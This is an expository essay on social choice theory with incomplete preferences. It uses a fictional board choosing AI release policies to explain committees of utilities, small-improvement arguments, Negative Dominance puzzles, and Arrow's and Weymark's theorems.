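# Choosing among AI policies with incomplete preferences and committees of utilities

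## Policies, utilities and preferences with gaps

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' views into a collective decision. Its standard examples are juries and elections, but a company's board faces the same problem when it decides whether to release a powerful AI model, as does a government when it chooses among rules for such models. The members disagree about the options. Some may also be unable to say which of two options they prefer, because they have no settled way of weighing things such as earlier medical benefits against a small chance of a serious accident.

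One response is to adopt a social welfare function, a formula that turns the members' utilities into one number for each option, and to choose the option with the highest number. This always gives an answer, except when options tie, but it needs information about the members that may not exist. The other response is to keep the members' utility functions separate, as a committee of utilities. This needs less information, but the collective ranking will have gaps, so it sometimes gives no answer.

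The word "policy" has two meanings in work on AI. In government and business it is a decision, such as releasing a model, delaying it or requiring an audit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists policies in this sense among the things a group may have to rank, along with public projects and election candidates. In machine learning a policy is a rule that tells an AI system how to act in each situation, such as how to reply in each possible conversation. People can prefer one policy to another in either sense, so the same theory covers both. In practice, a board can compare four decisions directly, but a chatbot has too many possible rules for anyone to list.

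### Indifferent and unranked

A person weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when she judges A to be at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, she strictly prefers A. If both hold, she is indifferent, meaning she judges A and B equally good. If neither holds, A and B are unranked, and her preference is incomplete.

Textbook decision theory rules out the last case with the completeness axiom, which requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) for any two options A and B. Another axiom, transitivity, requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes completeness as plausible for investment portfolios but much less plausible for options of very different kinds. For example, it is doubtful that anyone has to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

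Whether a person's preferences must be complete depends on what "preference" means. In the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists, she prefers whatever she chooses, so her preferences are automatically complete because she has to choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement about which option is better, and she may not have made one. A theory of group decisions needs this second meaning, because when a board is forced to vote, the result is weak evidence that its members thought the winner better than the alternatives. On this reading, most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill her gaps without breaking transitivity or the other requirements of rationality. A ranking that keeps all her preferences and fills in the rest is a completion.

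Gaps also differ in whether they can be closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates gaps that can close in only one way, which usually exist because the person lacks information or has not thought hard enough, from gaps that could close in several ways and gaps that cannot close. Its example of the last kind is someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) argues that such gaps need not come from lazy thinking. He imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as far as he can and still be unable to say that either rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other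 pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

When a board member cannot rank an audit against a pause, the board would like to know which kind of gap this is. She may be waiting for a test result, in which case the board should get it for her, or she may be unable to rank them even though she already has every result she will ever get.

### The small-improvement test

A gap and a tie look alike from outside, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. The standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. Suppose she judges neither A nor B to be better, and is then offered A+, which is A with a small extra that she certainly wants. If A and B were tied, the extra would make her prefer A+ to B, so if she still doesn't, they were not tied.

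The best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells, comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, so the original two were not equally good. Ruth Chang later gave the argument its general form and its name, but R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

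The step from "tied" to "A+ beats B" relies on transitivity, as *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* emphasizes. Someone who trusts completeness more than transitivity can keep completeness and give up transitivity instead. The usual objection to doing so is the "money pump". Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B, prefers A+ to A, and (because completeness requires her to compare them) finds B at least as good as A+. Starting with A+, she should be willing to swap it for B, then B for A, and then pay a little to get A+ back, which leaves her with the same option and less money. This is some reason to keep transitivity, but it does not decisively favor gaps, because a person with unranked options who accepts every swap she does not actively object to can also go from A+ to B to A and end up worse off.

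Other critics accept transitivity but dispute the comparisons. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the test fails because some of these comparisons may be indeterminate, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Another worry is that the careers do have a ranking but people don't know it. Chang accepts the test but thinks the careers are still comparable, through a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

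These disputes matter less than they might seem to for a group with a decision to make, because the member cannot rank the two options today, whether the reason lies in the values, the language or her knowledge. Recording a tie would misreport her preferences. The test also does not show that she is unable to choose rationally. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness, and conclude that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

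### Utility, lotteries and the four policies

A utility function represents a preference by assigning higher numbers to better options. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. The order alone doesn't determine how far apart the options are, so the usual way to measure that is to introduce lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities.

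This method of measuring utility goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It assigns 10 to a person's best option and 0 to her worst. The score of any option in between depends on which lottery over the best and worst she considers exactly as good. If that lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of the best, the option scores 7. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, here 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy their axioms, which include completeness and transitivity, ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. The choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Her numbers still describe the same preferences if they are all multiplied by the same positive constant, or if a constant is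 added to all of them.

Suppose a company has built a powerful model, and two board members have to choose among four policies for what to do with it. One, nicknamed Benefit, cares mostly about the good people could do with the model. The other, nicknamed Safety, cares mostly about what could go wrong. The members and their scores are fictional.

| Policy | Benefit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| R: release now | 10 | 0 |
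| S: staged release with audits | 7 | 6 |
| L: limited release without audits | 6 | 5 |
| P: one-year pause | 0 | 10 |

Benefit assigns S a utility of 7, which means it ranks S equal to a 70 per cent chance of R and a 30 per cent chance of P. Safety assigns S a utility of 6, so it ranks S equal to a 60 per cent chance of P and a 40 per cent chance of R. A fair coin toss between R and P has an expected utility of 5 under both, so both rank S above the coin toss.

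The same table could describe one regulator who feels the pull of both outlooks and cannot decide how much each should count. Each column is then one way of completing her preferences. Philosophers often model an undecided agent this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, and it takes more utility functions to model a more undecided agent. When some members of a group are themselves undecided, the multiple utilities come both from differences between members and from those members' indecision.

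The arithmetic is the same for the board and the regulator, but the board's columns represent different people, while the regulator's represent her own two outlooks. If the regulator eventually settles on an exchange rate between her outlooks, she has made up her mind and nobody has grounds to complain. An exchange rate between two people fixes how much of one person's loss the other's gain can justify, and the person who loses may well object.

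### One formula or a committee

The most familiar social welfare function is the utilitarian sum. Adding across the rows gives 10 for R, 13 for S, 11 for L and 10 for P, so S ranks first. Maximin, another social welfare function, scores each option by the utility it gives the worst-off member. R scores 0, S scores 6, L scores 5 and P scores 0, so S ranks first again.

The winner depends on the scales, however. Multiplying Safety's column by three changes none of Safety's preferences, but the sums become 10, 25, 21 and 30, so the pause wins. Dividing Safety's original column by ten instead makes immediate release win. Maximin also depends on the scales. If we add 100 to each of Safety's original scores, Benefit has the lowest score in every row, so maximin picks immediate release too.

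The formulas need an interpersonal comparison of utility, a claim that relates one person's scale to another's, and the lottery method does not provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds. The utilitarian sum requires a comparison of units, which relates gains and losses, such as whether moving from S to R helps Benefit more than it hurts Safety. Maximin requires a comparison of levels, which relates positions, such as whether Benefit under P is worse off than Safety under R. Both members have a 10 in the table because each has a favourite, but Benefit's 10 might stand for great joy and Safety's for mild relief.

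Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory, thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. Others are less strict. Comparisons between people are hard to defend if utility means a felt experience that only the person having it can access, but easier if it means something like resources or what a person is able to do. One could also stipulate that everyone's best option counts the same and everyone's worst option counts the same, which is how a careless reader might take the table. But this treats someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well served when each gets their favourite, which seems unfair to the modest eater.

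A committee of utilities can rank options without these comparisons. The simplest procedure is the unanimity rule, under which one option ranks at least as high as another only if every utility function in the committee ranks it at least as high. The rule uses only the order within each column, so rescaling a column cannot change the outcome. It is an aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns a set of member preferences into a collective ranking. (Arrow called such a procedure a "social welfare function" and proved that no procedure that always yields a complete and transitive ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.)

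The four policies form six pairs, and five of those pairs are gaps. The collective ranking puts S above L because S scores higher for both members, 7 to 6 and 6 to 5. R is first under Benefit and last under Safety, so it is unranked against the other three. P is last under Benefit and first under Safety, so it is also unranked against S and L.

The small-improvement test applies to these collective gaps too. L and R are unranked. Both members prefer S to L, but S still does not beat R. If a board secretary recorded every disputed pair as "equally good", L would equal R and R would equal S, so by transitivity L would equal S, even though both members prefer S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences lists treating conflicts as ties among the common ways of handling them, but warns that this lets a small disadvantage on one side cancel a large advantage on the other.

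An option is undominated if the collective ranking places no available alternative above it. L is dominated by S, while R, S and P are undominated. Sen calls undominated options "maximal" and reserves "optimal" for an option at least as good as every other. None of R, S and P is optimal. A determinate recommendation requires more than optimality, because the collective ranking must place one available option above all the others. S would meet this condition if the board had only S and L on its agenda. With all four policies on the agenda, unanimity rules out L but does not single out one of the remaining three.

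Sen considers it reasonable to choose any maximal option. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better, though either would have saved it. An arbitrary choice is harder for the board to accept, because either R or P gives one member the best outcome on the list and the other the worst. But the members cannot wait until they agree. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. If Benefit and Safety argue for a year while the model stays unreleased, they have chosen P.

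## One preference with gaps as a committee of utilities

The board's two utility functions produced one collective ranking with gaps. One can also start from a single ranking with gaps, such as an undecided regulator's, and look for a set of utility functions that all agree wherever she has a preference and disagree wherever she has none. If such a set exists, she ranks options exactly as a committee with those utility functions would under the unanimity rule, even if she decides alone.

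### Order dimension

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) introduces the idea with pizza. An agent prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, prefers both toppings together to either alone, and has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom. A committee can represent this ranking if each pizza is scored on several scales, so that one pizza is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every scale. Two scales are enough here, one for pepperoni and one for mushroom. Plain cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and the pizza with both (1, 1). Each scale is the utility function of one committee member, who wants one topping and does not care about the other. The smallest number of scales that works is the order dimension of the ranking, which is the size of the smallest committee that reproduces the ranking under unanimity.

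With a third topping, the committee can need three members. Suppose the agent always wants more toppings but will not trade any of them for others, so it does not rank olives alone against pepperoni with mushroom. Some member must then rank olives strictly above that pair, because if every member ranked the pair at least as high, the agent would too. Likewise, some member must rank pepperoni alone strictly above mushroom with olives. These must be different members, because anyone who held both views would rank olives above pepperoni with mushroom, that pair above pepperoni alone, pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives, and that pair above olives, which would put olives above themselves. The same argument applies to mushroom, so the committee needs a separate member for each topping.

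A ranking of finitely many options always has a finite committee, which can be built from the ranking's completions. For any gap between A and B, some completion puts A above B and another puts B above A. A committee of all the completions therefore disagrees about every gap and agrees about everything else, and one can then drop unneeded members. The board's ranking puts S (staged release) above L (limited release) and leaves R (release now) and P (pause) unranked against everything. It has twelve completions without ties, but Benefit's order (R, S, L, P) and Safety's order (P, S, L, R) are enough. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members, as Wentworth notes.

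Other pairs of members would produce the same collective ranking. A member who ranks the policies R, P, S, L and another who ranks them S, L, P, R also agree only that S beats L. The first member ranks a pause second, which neither Benefit nor Safety does. Someone who sees only the collective ranking of the four policies cannot tell whether this pair or Benefit and Safety produced it.

A single utility function would lose information that the committee keeps. If it follows just one completion, it never contradicts the agent's preferences (Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function), but it doesn't show which pairs were gaps. Giving unranked options the same number works for the four pizzas, since pepperoni and mushroom can share a number between those for the plain pizza and the pizza with both toppings. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) explains that this method fails whenever an option is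 unranked against two others and the agent prefers one of those two to the other. This is why the board secretary's ties between L, R and S did not work.

Wentworth takes a gap between two pizzas to mean that the agent keeps whichever one it already has, so each member can veto successive offers. The unanimity rule alone implies only that neither pizza ranks above the other.

### The theorem for lotteries

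Order dimension ignores the strength of the members' preferences, but preferences over lotteries depend on it. Lotteries can also be used to distinguish the two boards that looked identical. Benefit and Safety both prefer S to a fair coin toss between R and P. The member with the order R, P, S, L must prefer the toss, because it ranks both R and P above S.

Wentworth leaves out uncertainty and calls the extension to it a wide-open problem, but economists had already proved a closely related result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that utility theory without completeness would need many-dimensional utility, which they thought less satisfactory and did not develop. In 1962 Robert Aumann argued that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of their axioms, since it is hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He looked for a single utility function that gives a higher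 expected utility to whichever lottery a person prefers, and equal expected utilities when she is indifferent. Like a weak utility function for pizzas, such a function ranks every pair, so it doesn't show where the preferences have gaps.

Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the gaps by using a set of functions. The theorem is easiest to state for a finite number of outcomes, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) do in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. Let p, q and r be lotteries over those outcomes. The axioms are:

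- Reflexivity: p ≽ p.
- Transitivity, as defined earlier but applied to lotteries.
- Mixture independence: if p ≽ q, then a lottery that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise is at least as good as one that gives q with probability λ and r otherwise.
- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the sequences approach p and q, then p ≽ q.

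A preference satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where each sum runs over the outcomes x. In words, p is at least as good as q exactly when every member of the committee gives p at least as high an expected utility. If the preference is also complete, one function is enough and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's own theorem.

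Dubra and colleagues also proved the theorem for many infinite sets of outcomes, such as all sums of money between zero and a million. Shapley and Baucells had worked in a more abstract setting and relied on an extra technical condition, which Dubra and colleagues found hard to derive from any natural assumption about preferences.

The continuity axiom rules out more than its technical wording suggests. Suppose a regulator cares about benefits only when two policies carry exactly the same risk of a serious accident. She prefers a policy with no benefits to one with large benefits whenever the first is even slightly less risky. Once the risks are equal, her preference reverses. This violates continuity, so no committee of this kind represents her.

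### The cone behind the committee

The proof of the theorem represents preferences geometrically, using the changes in probability between lotteries. Moving from L to S raises the probability of S by 1 and lowers the probability of L by 1. Moving from "30 per cent L, otherwise R" to "30 per cent S, otherwise R" is the same change at three-tenths the size. By mixture independence, either both changes are acceptable or neither is, so the 70 per cent chance of R that the last two lotteries share makes no difference.

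The sum of two acceptable changes is also acceptable. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then an even mixture of p and r is at least as good as an even mixture of q and r, which is at least as good as an even mixture of q and s. The set of acceptable changes therefore contains every sum and every positive multiple of its elements, which makes it a convex cone. Continuity makes the cone closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

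With three outcomes, the cone can be drawn in a plane. Each change in probabilities is an arrow from a point that represents no change, and the acceptable arrows typically fill a wedge with its tip at that point. A utility function divides the plane with a straight line through the same point. Changes on one side of the line lower its expected utility, and the rest are acceptable. The wedge is where the acceptable sides of two utility functions overlap, so each edge of the wedge lies on one committee member's line.

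For cones in general, the proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem. If a change lies outside a closed convex cone, a flat boundary separates it from the cone. That boundary defines a utility function that assigns a value of zero or more to every change in the cone and a negative value to the change outside it. The committee consists of one such utility function for each unacceptable change. A complete preference needs only one member because its cone is a half-space.

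With four outcomes, the cone is three-dimensional and can have a round cross-section, like an ice-cream cone. Finitely many flat sides can't form a round cone, so the committee needs infinitely many members. One example from Danan and colleagues features a person with a disc of utility functions over four outcomes. Without lotteries, a committee that represents a ranking of four options never needs more than a few members.

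The preference determines its cone uniquely, but the list of members can vary. Doubling all of Benefit's utilities leaves the preference unchanged, and so does adding a moderate member whose utilities average the two columns (5 for R, 6.5 for S, 5.5 for L and 5 for P). The moderate agrees with Benefit and Safety whenever they agree with each other, so no gap opens or closes. Adding seven moderates between Benefit and Safety would also leave the ranking of every lottery unchanged. Dubra and colleagues showed that two committees represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same closed cone of utility functions, meaning the same set of functions after adding all constants, positive multiples, sums and limits.

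This is why a committee representation does not prove that an agent has parts. A regulator might follow a written rule that allows a change only if neither the estimated benefit nor the estimated safety goes down. A committee of two utilities would represent her preferences, even if her mind contained nothing like two members arguing. Wentworth goes beyond the mathematics when he suggests that humans behave much like a committee of utility maximizers, and bets that a complete brain scan would reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other. He may be right about brains, but a single mechanism could produce the same preferences, so his view needs evidence other than the preferences themselves.

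### A coin toss that beats M

Taking expected utilities and then requiring unanimity can have an odd result. Suppose S and L are no longer available, and somebody proposes a new policy, M, that would release the model only to a few outside researchers.

| Option | Benefit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| R: release now | 10 | 0 |
| P: one-year pause | 0 | 10 |
| M: release to a few researchers | 4 | 4 |
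| Fair coin toss between R and P | 5 | 5 |

Both members prefer the toss to M, 5 to 4, so the unanimity rule ranks it above M. But R is unranked against M, because Safety would lose by it, and P is unranked against M, because Benefit would lose. The board thus prefers a coin toss to M while preferring neither of the policies that the toss can produce. (Whether M could come first under some weighting of the members is a separate question.)

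The board violates a principle that Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, a lottery f is strictly preferred to a lottery g only if some possible outcome of f is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of g. Nobody objects to this when preferences are complete, since it then means that f cannot be better than g if every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f. Lederman thinks the principle is no less plausible when preferences have gaps, because someone who plays a lottery receives one of its prizes, not their average.

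Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) shows that the problem is not only a questionable habit of averaging. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks and wants more of both. She cannot rank gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles against keeping what she has, nor can she rank gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks against it. A fair coin will decide which of the two trades she makes. On average she gains one of each, which she would certainly want. The board's choice has the same structure. Compared with M, R gives 6 more Benefit and 4 less Safety, while P gives 4 less Benefit and 6 more Safety, so a coin toss between them gives 1 more of each on average.

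Mira could refuse to average over both goods at once. Lederman therefore assumes only that she treats a lottery as equal to its average when its prizes differ in just one of the goods, which is roughly what it means to value each good steadily and to be neutral about risk. Mixture independence does the rest:

1. A four-sided die gives her four matchsticks, takes four matchsticks, gives her four marbles or takes four marbles. The matchstick faces average out to nothing and so do the marble faces, so she is indifferent between rolling the die and keeping what she has.
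2. Now add four marbles to the face that takes matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the face that takes marbles. She now prefers rolling the die.
3. Two faces of the improved die give four marbles and either take four matchsticks or leave them alone. Together they are as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks for certain. The other two faces are likewise as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
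4. The improved die is therefore exactly as good as the coin toss between the two trades, and Mira must prefer the toss to what she has.

Mira therefore prefers a toss even though she prefers neither of its prizes. This is due to the mixture independence axiom. The committee theorem also needs that axiom, so anyone who represents preferences like hers by a committee of utilities has to give up Negative Dominance.

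Lederman finds this hard to accept because Mira does not enjoy gambling for its own sake, so a preference for the toss ought to come from a preference for something she might win. If she could keep what she has or make either trade, she could reasonably keep what she has. It would be strange if replacing the two trades with a coin toss between them obliged her to gamble.

### The argument for complete rankings

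The same principle can be used to argue that the ranking of outcomes has no gaps. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better than the other, and that slightly higher pay wouldn't make the artist's life better than the banker's. A single coin toss will decide which life each of two people leads.

| | Heads | Tails |
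|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann an artist, Bob a banker | Ann a banker, Bob an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both better-paid artists | Both bankers |

In Lottery 1, one of Ann and Bob becomes an artist and the other a banker, with even chances of which is which. In Lottery 2, there is an even chance that both become artists or both become bankers, and artists are paid slightly better. Each of them therefore has better prospects in Lottery 2, and it is hard to deny that a lottery with better prospects for everyone is better overall. But no outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Two bankers differ from one artist and one banker in a single life, and a banker's life is neither better nor worse than an artist's. The same goes for two artists, and slightly better pay does not change this. Negative Dominance holds that a lottery is better than another only if at least one of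 its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other, so it implies that Lottery 2 is not better.

At least one of these conflicting claims must be rejected, and Tarsney and colleagues use the conflict to argue against unranked outcomes in general, including gaps between larger and smaller populations or between total welfare and equality. Their principle about prospects is weak because it applies only if each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries and, for any given life, Lottery 2 gives each person at least as great a chance of a life at least that good. A defender of gaps can still reject the principle, as some egalitarians do, but then has to explain why a lottery that improves everyone's prospects is no better.

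### Hare's case

An older puzzle looks similar but depends on a different point. It comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010), and Lederman retells it. In the board's case, suppose both members think a free security patch would improve R to R+ and P to P+, but by so little that R+ is still unranked against P, and P+ against R.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain toss | R | P |
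| Sweetened toss | P+ | R+ |

On one side, the board could swap heads and tails in the sweetened toss without changing any probability. It would then get R+ where the plain toss gives R, and P+ where the plain toss gives P. Both are improvements, so it should choose the sweetened toss. On the other side, the board knows that, as the table stands, it will not prefer the sweetened toss's outcome to the plain toss's, however the coin lands. Under a principle Hare called Recognition, either choice is then permissible.

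Recognition is stronger than Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance does not apply to Hare's case, because R+ is better than R even though they come up on different sides of the coin. Relabelling the coin makes no difference with M, since both R and P are unranked against M. One can therefore insist on the sweetened toss and still deny that a coin toss between R and P is better than M. Lederman finds this combination attractive.

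The case against Recognition seems strong. The sweetened toss is at least as likely as the plain toss to reach any given standard, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and very few of them would choose a dominated lottery. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends a version of Recognition, argued in 2014 that it makes no sense to demand a choice that is certain to bring no improvement, and accused her opponents of an "expected-value fetish". Ralf Bader replied in 2018 that stochastic dominance is enough to rule out Recognition. Stochastic dominance doesn't depend on expected values, so the accusation doesn't apply to people who choose the sweetened toss for that reason. It applies better to someone who insists on the coin toss over M.

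### Replies from defenders of gaps

Tarsney and colleagues think that a defender of gaps would most naturally reject Negative Dominance. Rejecting it is easiest for someone who regards a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. The regulator, for example, has not settled how much benefit and safety should count. Whatever exchange rate she adopts, the toss will score 5 and M will score 4, and at least one of R and P will beat M, though which one depends on the rate. She can therefore be sure that the toss is better than M without being sure that R is or that P is. Lederman accepts that this would partly explain her preference. But the explanation is not available to someone who thinks that the values themselves leave the options unranked, because on that view there is no complete ranking to be unsure about.

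A real board can also explain its preference for the toss without appealing to indeterminacy. Benefit prefers the toss because it might lead to R, and Safety prefers it because it might lead to P. Each satisfies Negative Dominance, so only the collective ranking violates it. Lederman notes that this appeal to people's prospects loses its force for Mira, because marbles and matchsticks have no interests. It seems equally weak for the regulator's two outlooks. The violation is therefore less worrying for a board than for one undecided person, although Safety will have reason to regret the toss if the coin picks R.

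Someone who would rather keep Negative Dominance can give up mixture independence. Lederman develops such a theory, in which a lottery is as good as its average only if the person can rank all its prizes against each other. A toss between S and L would still be worth 6.5 to Benefit and 5.5 to Safety, because S ranks above L. The toss between R and P would have no such value and would stay unranked against M. Lederman proved that the theory is consistent with both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance.

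A person who accepts the theory can no longer use the committee theorem, and she has to reject a step in the argument about Mira's die without a good account of what is wrong with it. Economists have long studied people who violate independence because they dislike risk, but their theories allow risk aversion without requiring it, and Mira is neutral about risk. For the board, leaving the toss unranked against M would also override a preference that both members share. This would break the Pareto condition, which requires a group to rank one option above another if every member does.

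Another response is to restrict where gaps can occur. In Lederman's first proof, two options are unranked against what the person has, but a point on the line between them is better. In 2008, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied preferences for which this cannot happen. With such preferences, the board could not leave both R and P unranked against M. But if a person cannot weigh a large gain in benefit against a loss of safety, it would be odd if she could always weigh the reverse trade, and allowing gaps in both trades brings the problem back.

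Lederman thinks the puzzle should make people somewhat more confident that rational preferences must be complete, but that it is not strong evidence, because being better may be one relation for outcomes and another for gambles. People can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, and their difficulty comparing two casino bets gives them no reason to doubt that judgment. Similarly, a regulator may be unable to say whether the coin toss is better than M and still have good reason to leave R and P unranked.

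## Arrow's theorem when the collective ranking may have gaps

The unanimity rule left five of the board's six pairs of policies unranked. Majority voting can rank more of them, but it has a defect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose the board has dropped L (limited release) and now has three members, who rank the remaining policies as follows.

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
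|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | R | S | P |
| Auditor | S | P | R |
| Sceptic | P | R | S |

Auditor wants a staged release with audits (S) and would rather pause (P) than release the model without audits (R). Sceptic wants a pause, but thinks audits create false confidence and so prefers R to S. Benefit and Sceptic prefer R to S, Benefit and Auditor prefer S to P, and Auditor and Sceptic prefer P to R. The majority ranking is therefore cyclic, and no policy is undominated because each loses to another by two votes to one.

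### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow proved that the trouble extends far beyond majority voting. His theorem, in the form he gave it in 1963, concerns aggregation rules with these properties:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and transitive member rankings.
- The Pareto condition: if every member ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of two options depends only on how members judge those two. If Sceptic changes its mind about P, for example, the collective ranking of R and S stays the same.
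- Collective rationality: the collective ranking is always complete and transitive.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of members, every such rule has a dictator, a member whose strict preferences the group always adopts. When no ranking contains ties, the converse also holds, so the rules that satisfy the Pareto condition and IIA are exactly the dictatorships (*Dictatorial profiles*, 2026).

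Majority voting fails only on transitivity. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, show that any rule that keeps the other conditions, has no dictator and ranks every pair will produce a cycle through all the options for some combination of member rankings, with at least one strict preference in the cycle. Such a cycle through all four original policies leaves no winner, whereas a cycle among only three could still leave the fourth on top.

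Replacing the members' rankings with utility functions does not help unless the units are comparable across members. A utility scale shows how strong a preference between two options is only relative to a third option, and IIA requires the rule to rank each pair using only the members' utilities for that pair.

### Where the proof needs completeness

One standard proof works by finding decisive groups. A group of members is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, no matter how the other members rank the two.

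1. *Power over one pair spreads to all pairs.* Suppose a group G can get R above S when everyone outside G prefers S. Let the members of G rank R, S, P in that order, and let everyone else put S first and rank R and P however they like. The collective ranking has R above S by assumption and S above P by the Pareto condition, so it has R above P by transitivity. The outsiders' views about R and P made no difference, and IIA makes their views about S irrelevant to this pair. G is therefore decisive for R over P. Similar arguments extend its power to every other pair.
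2. *A decisive group can shrink.* Suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Split it in two, and let one part rank the policies as Benefit does, the other as Auditor does, and everyone outside G as Sceptic does. All of G prefers S to P, so S ranks above P. Only the Auditor part prefers S to R. If the collective ranking puts S above R, the Auditor part has prevailed against everyone else, so by step 1 it is decisive. If not, then *by completeness* R ranks at least as high as S, and by transitivity R ranks above P. Only the Benefit part prefers R to P, so that part is decisive. Either way, a smaller group than G is decisive.
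3. *One member remains.* The Pareto condition makes the whole board decisive. Shrinking it repeatedly leaves a decisive group of one, who is a dictator.

Without completeness, step 2 breaks down. The collective ranking can leave R and S unranked, in which case neither part of G has prevailed.

*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) separates the effects of transitivity and completeness more sharply. Transitivity implies that if two groups are decisive, the group of members they share is also decisive. Completeness implies that whenever a board splits into two camps, one of them is decisive. One would want to deny this second claim about Benefit and Safety, since neither has any obvious right to overrule the other.

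### Weymark's theorem

If the collective ranking can be incomplete, the remaining conditions can hold without a dictator, as they do under the unanimity rule. The rule satisfies the Pareto condition, and it satisfies IIA because it compares two options using only the members' rankings of those two. Its ranking is transitive because every member's ranking is. On a board with at least two members, nobody is a dictator, because any other member can block her preference. But Benefit, Auditor and Sceptic disagree about every pair, so the rule leaves R, S and P unranked against one another and undominated.

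One might hope for a less timid rule that also avoids dictatorship. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that the alternatives are few. If a rule satisfies Arrow's conditions except that its ranking may have gaps, there is exactly one group of members with the following two powers:

- Whenever all of them rank one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
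- Whenever two of them have opposite strict preferences about a pair, the collective ranking leaves that pair unranked.

Such a group is an oligarchy. A dictator is an oligarchy of one, and under the unanimity rule the whole board is the oligarchy. On a board of five, the oligarchy might be three members who apply the unanimity rule among themselves. The other two could then matter only when none of the three has a strict preference that settles or blocks the comparison, for example when all three are indifferent.

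The vetoes follow from the shrinking argument. Because the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive, there is a smallest decisive group, which lies inside all the others. Suppose Benefit belongs to it and ranks R, S, P in that order, while the rest of the group put S last and everyone outside it puts S first. The whole group prefers R to S, so R ranks above S. If P ranked at least as high as R, P would also rank above S. But only the rest of the group prefer P to S, so they would be decisive without Benefit, which is impossible because no smaller group is decisive. P therefore cannot rank at least as high as R. The others were free to rank R and P in any way, so by IIA Benefit can block P from ranking at least as high as R whenever it prefers R to P. An oligarch who prefers P to R can block R for the same reason, so the two together leave the pair unranked.

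If the collective ranking must stay the same when members swap rankings with each other, then every member must be an oligarch. Otherwise, a swap between a member with a veto and one without could change the result. Weymark also strengthens the Pareto condition to cover indifference. If every member ranks one option at least as high as another, the group must too, and if at least one member also ranks it strictly higher, the group must rank it strictly higher. Only the unanimity rule satisfies all these requirements.

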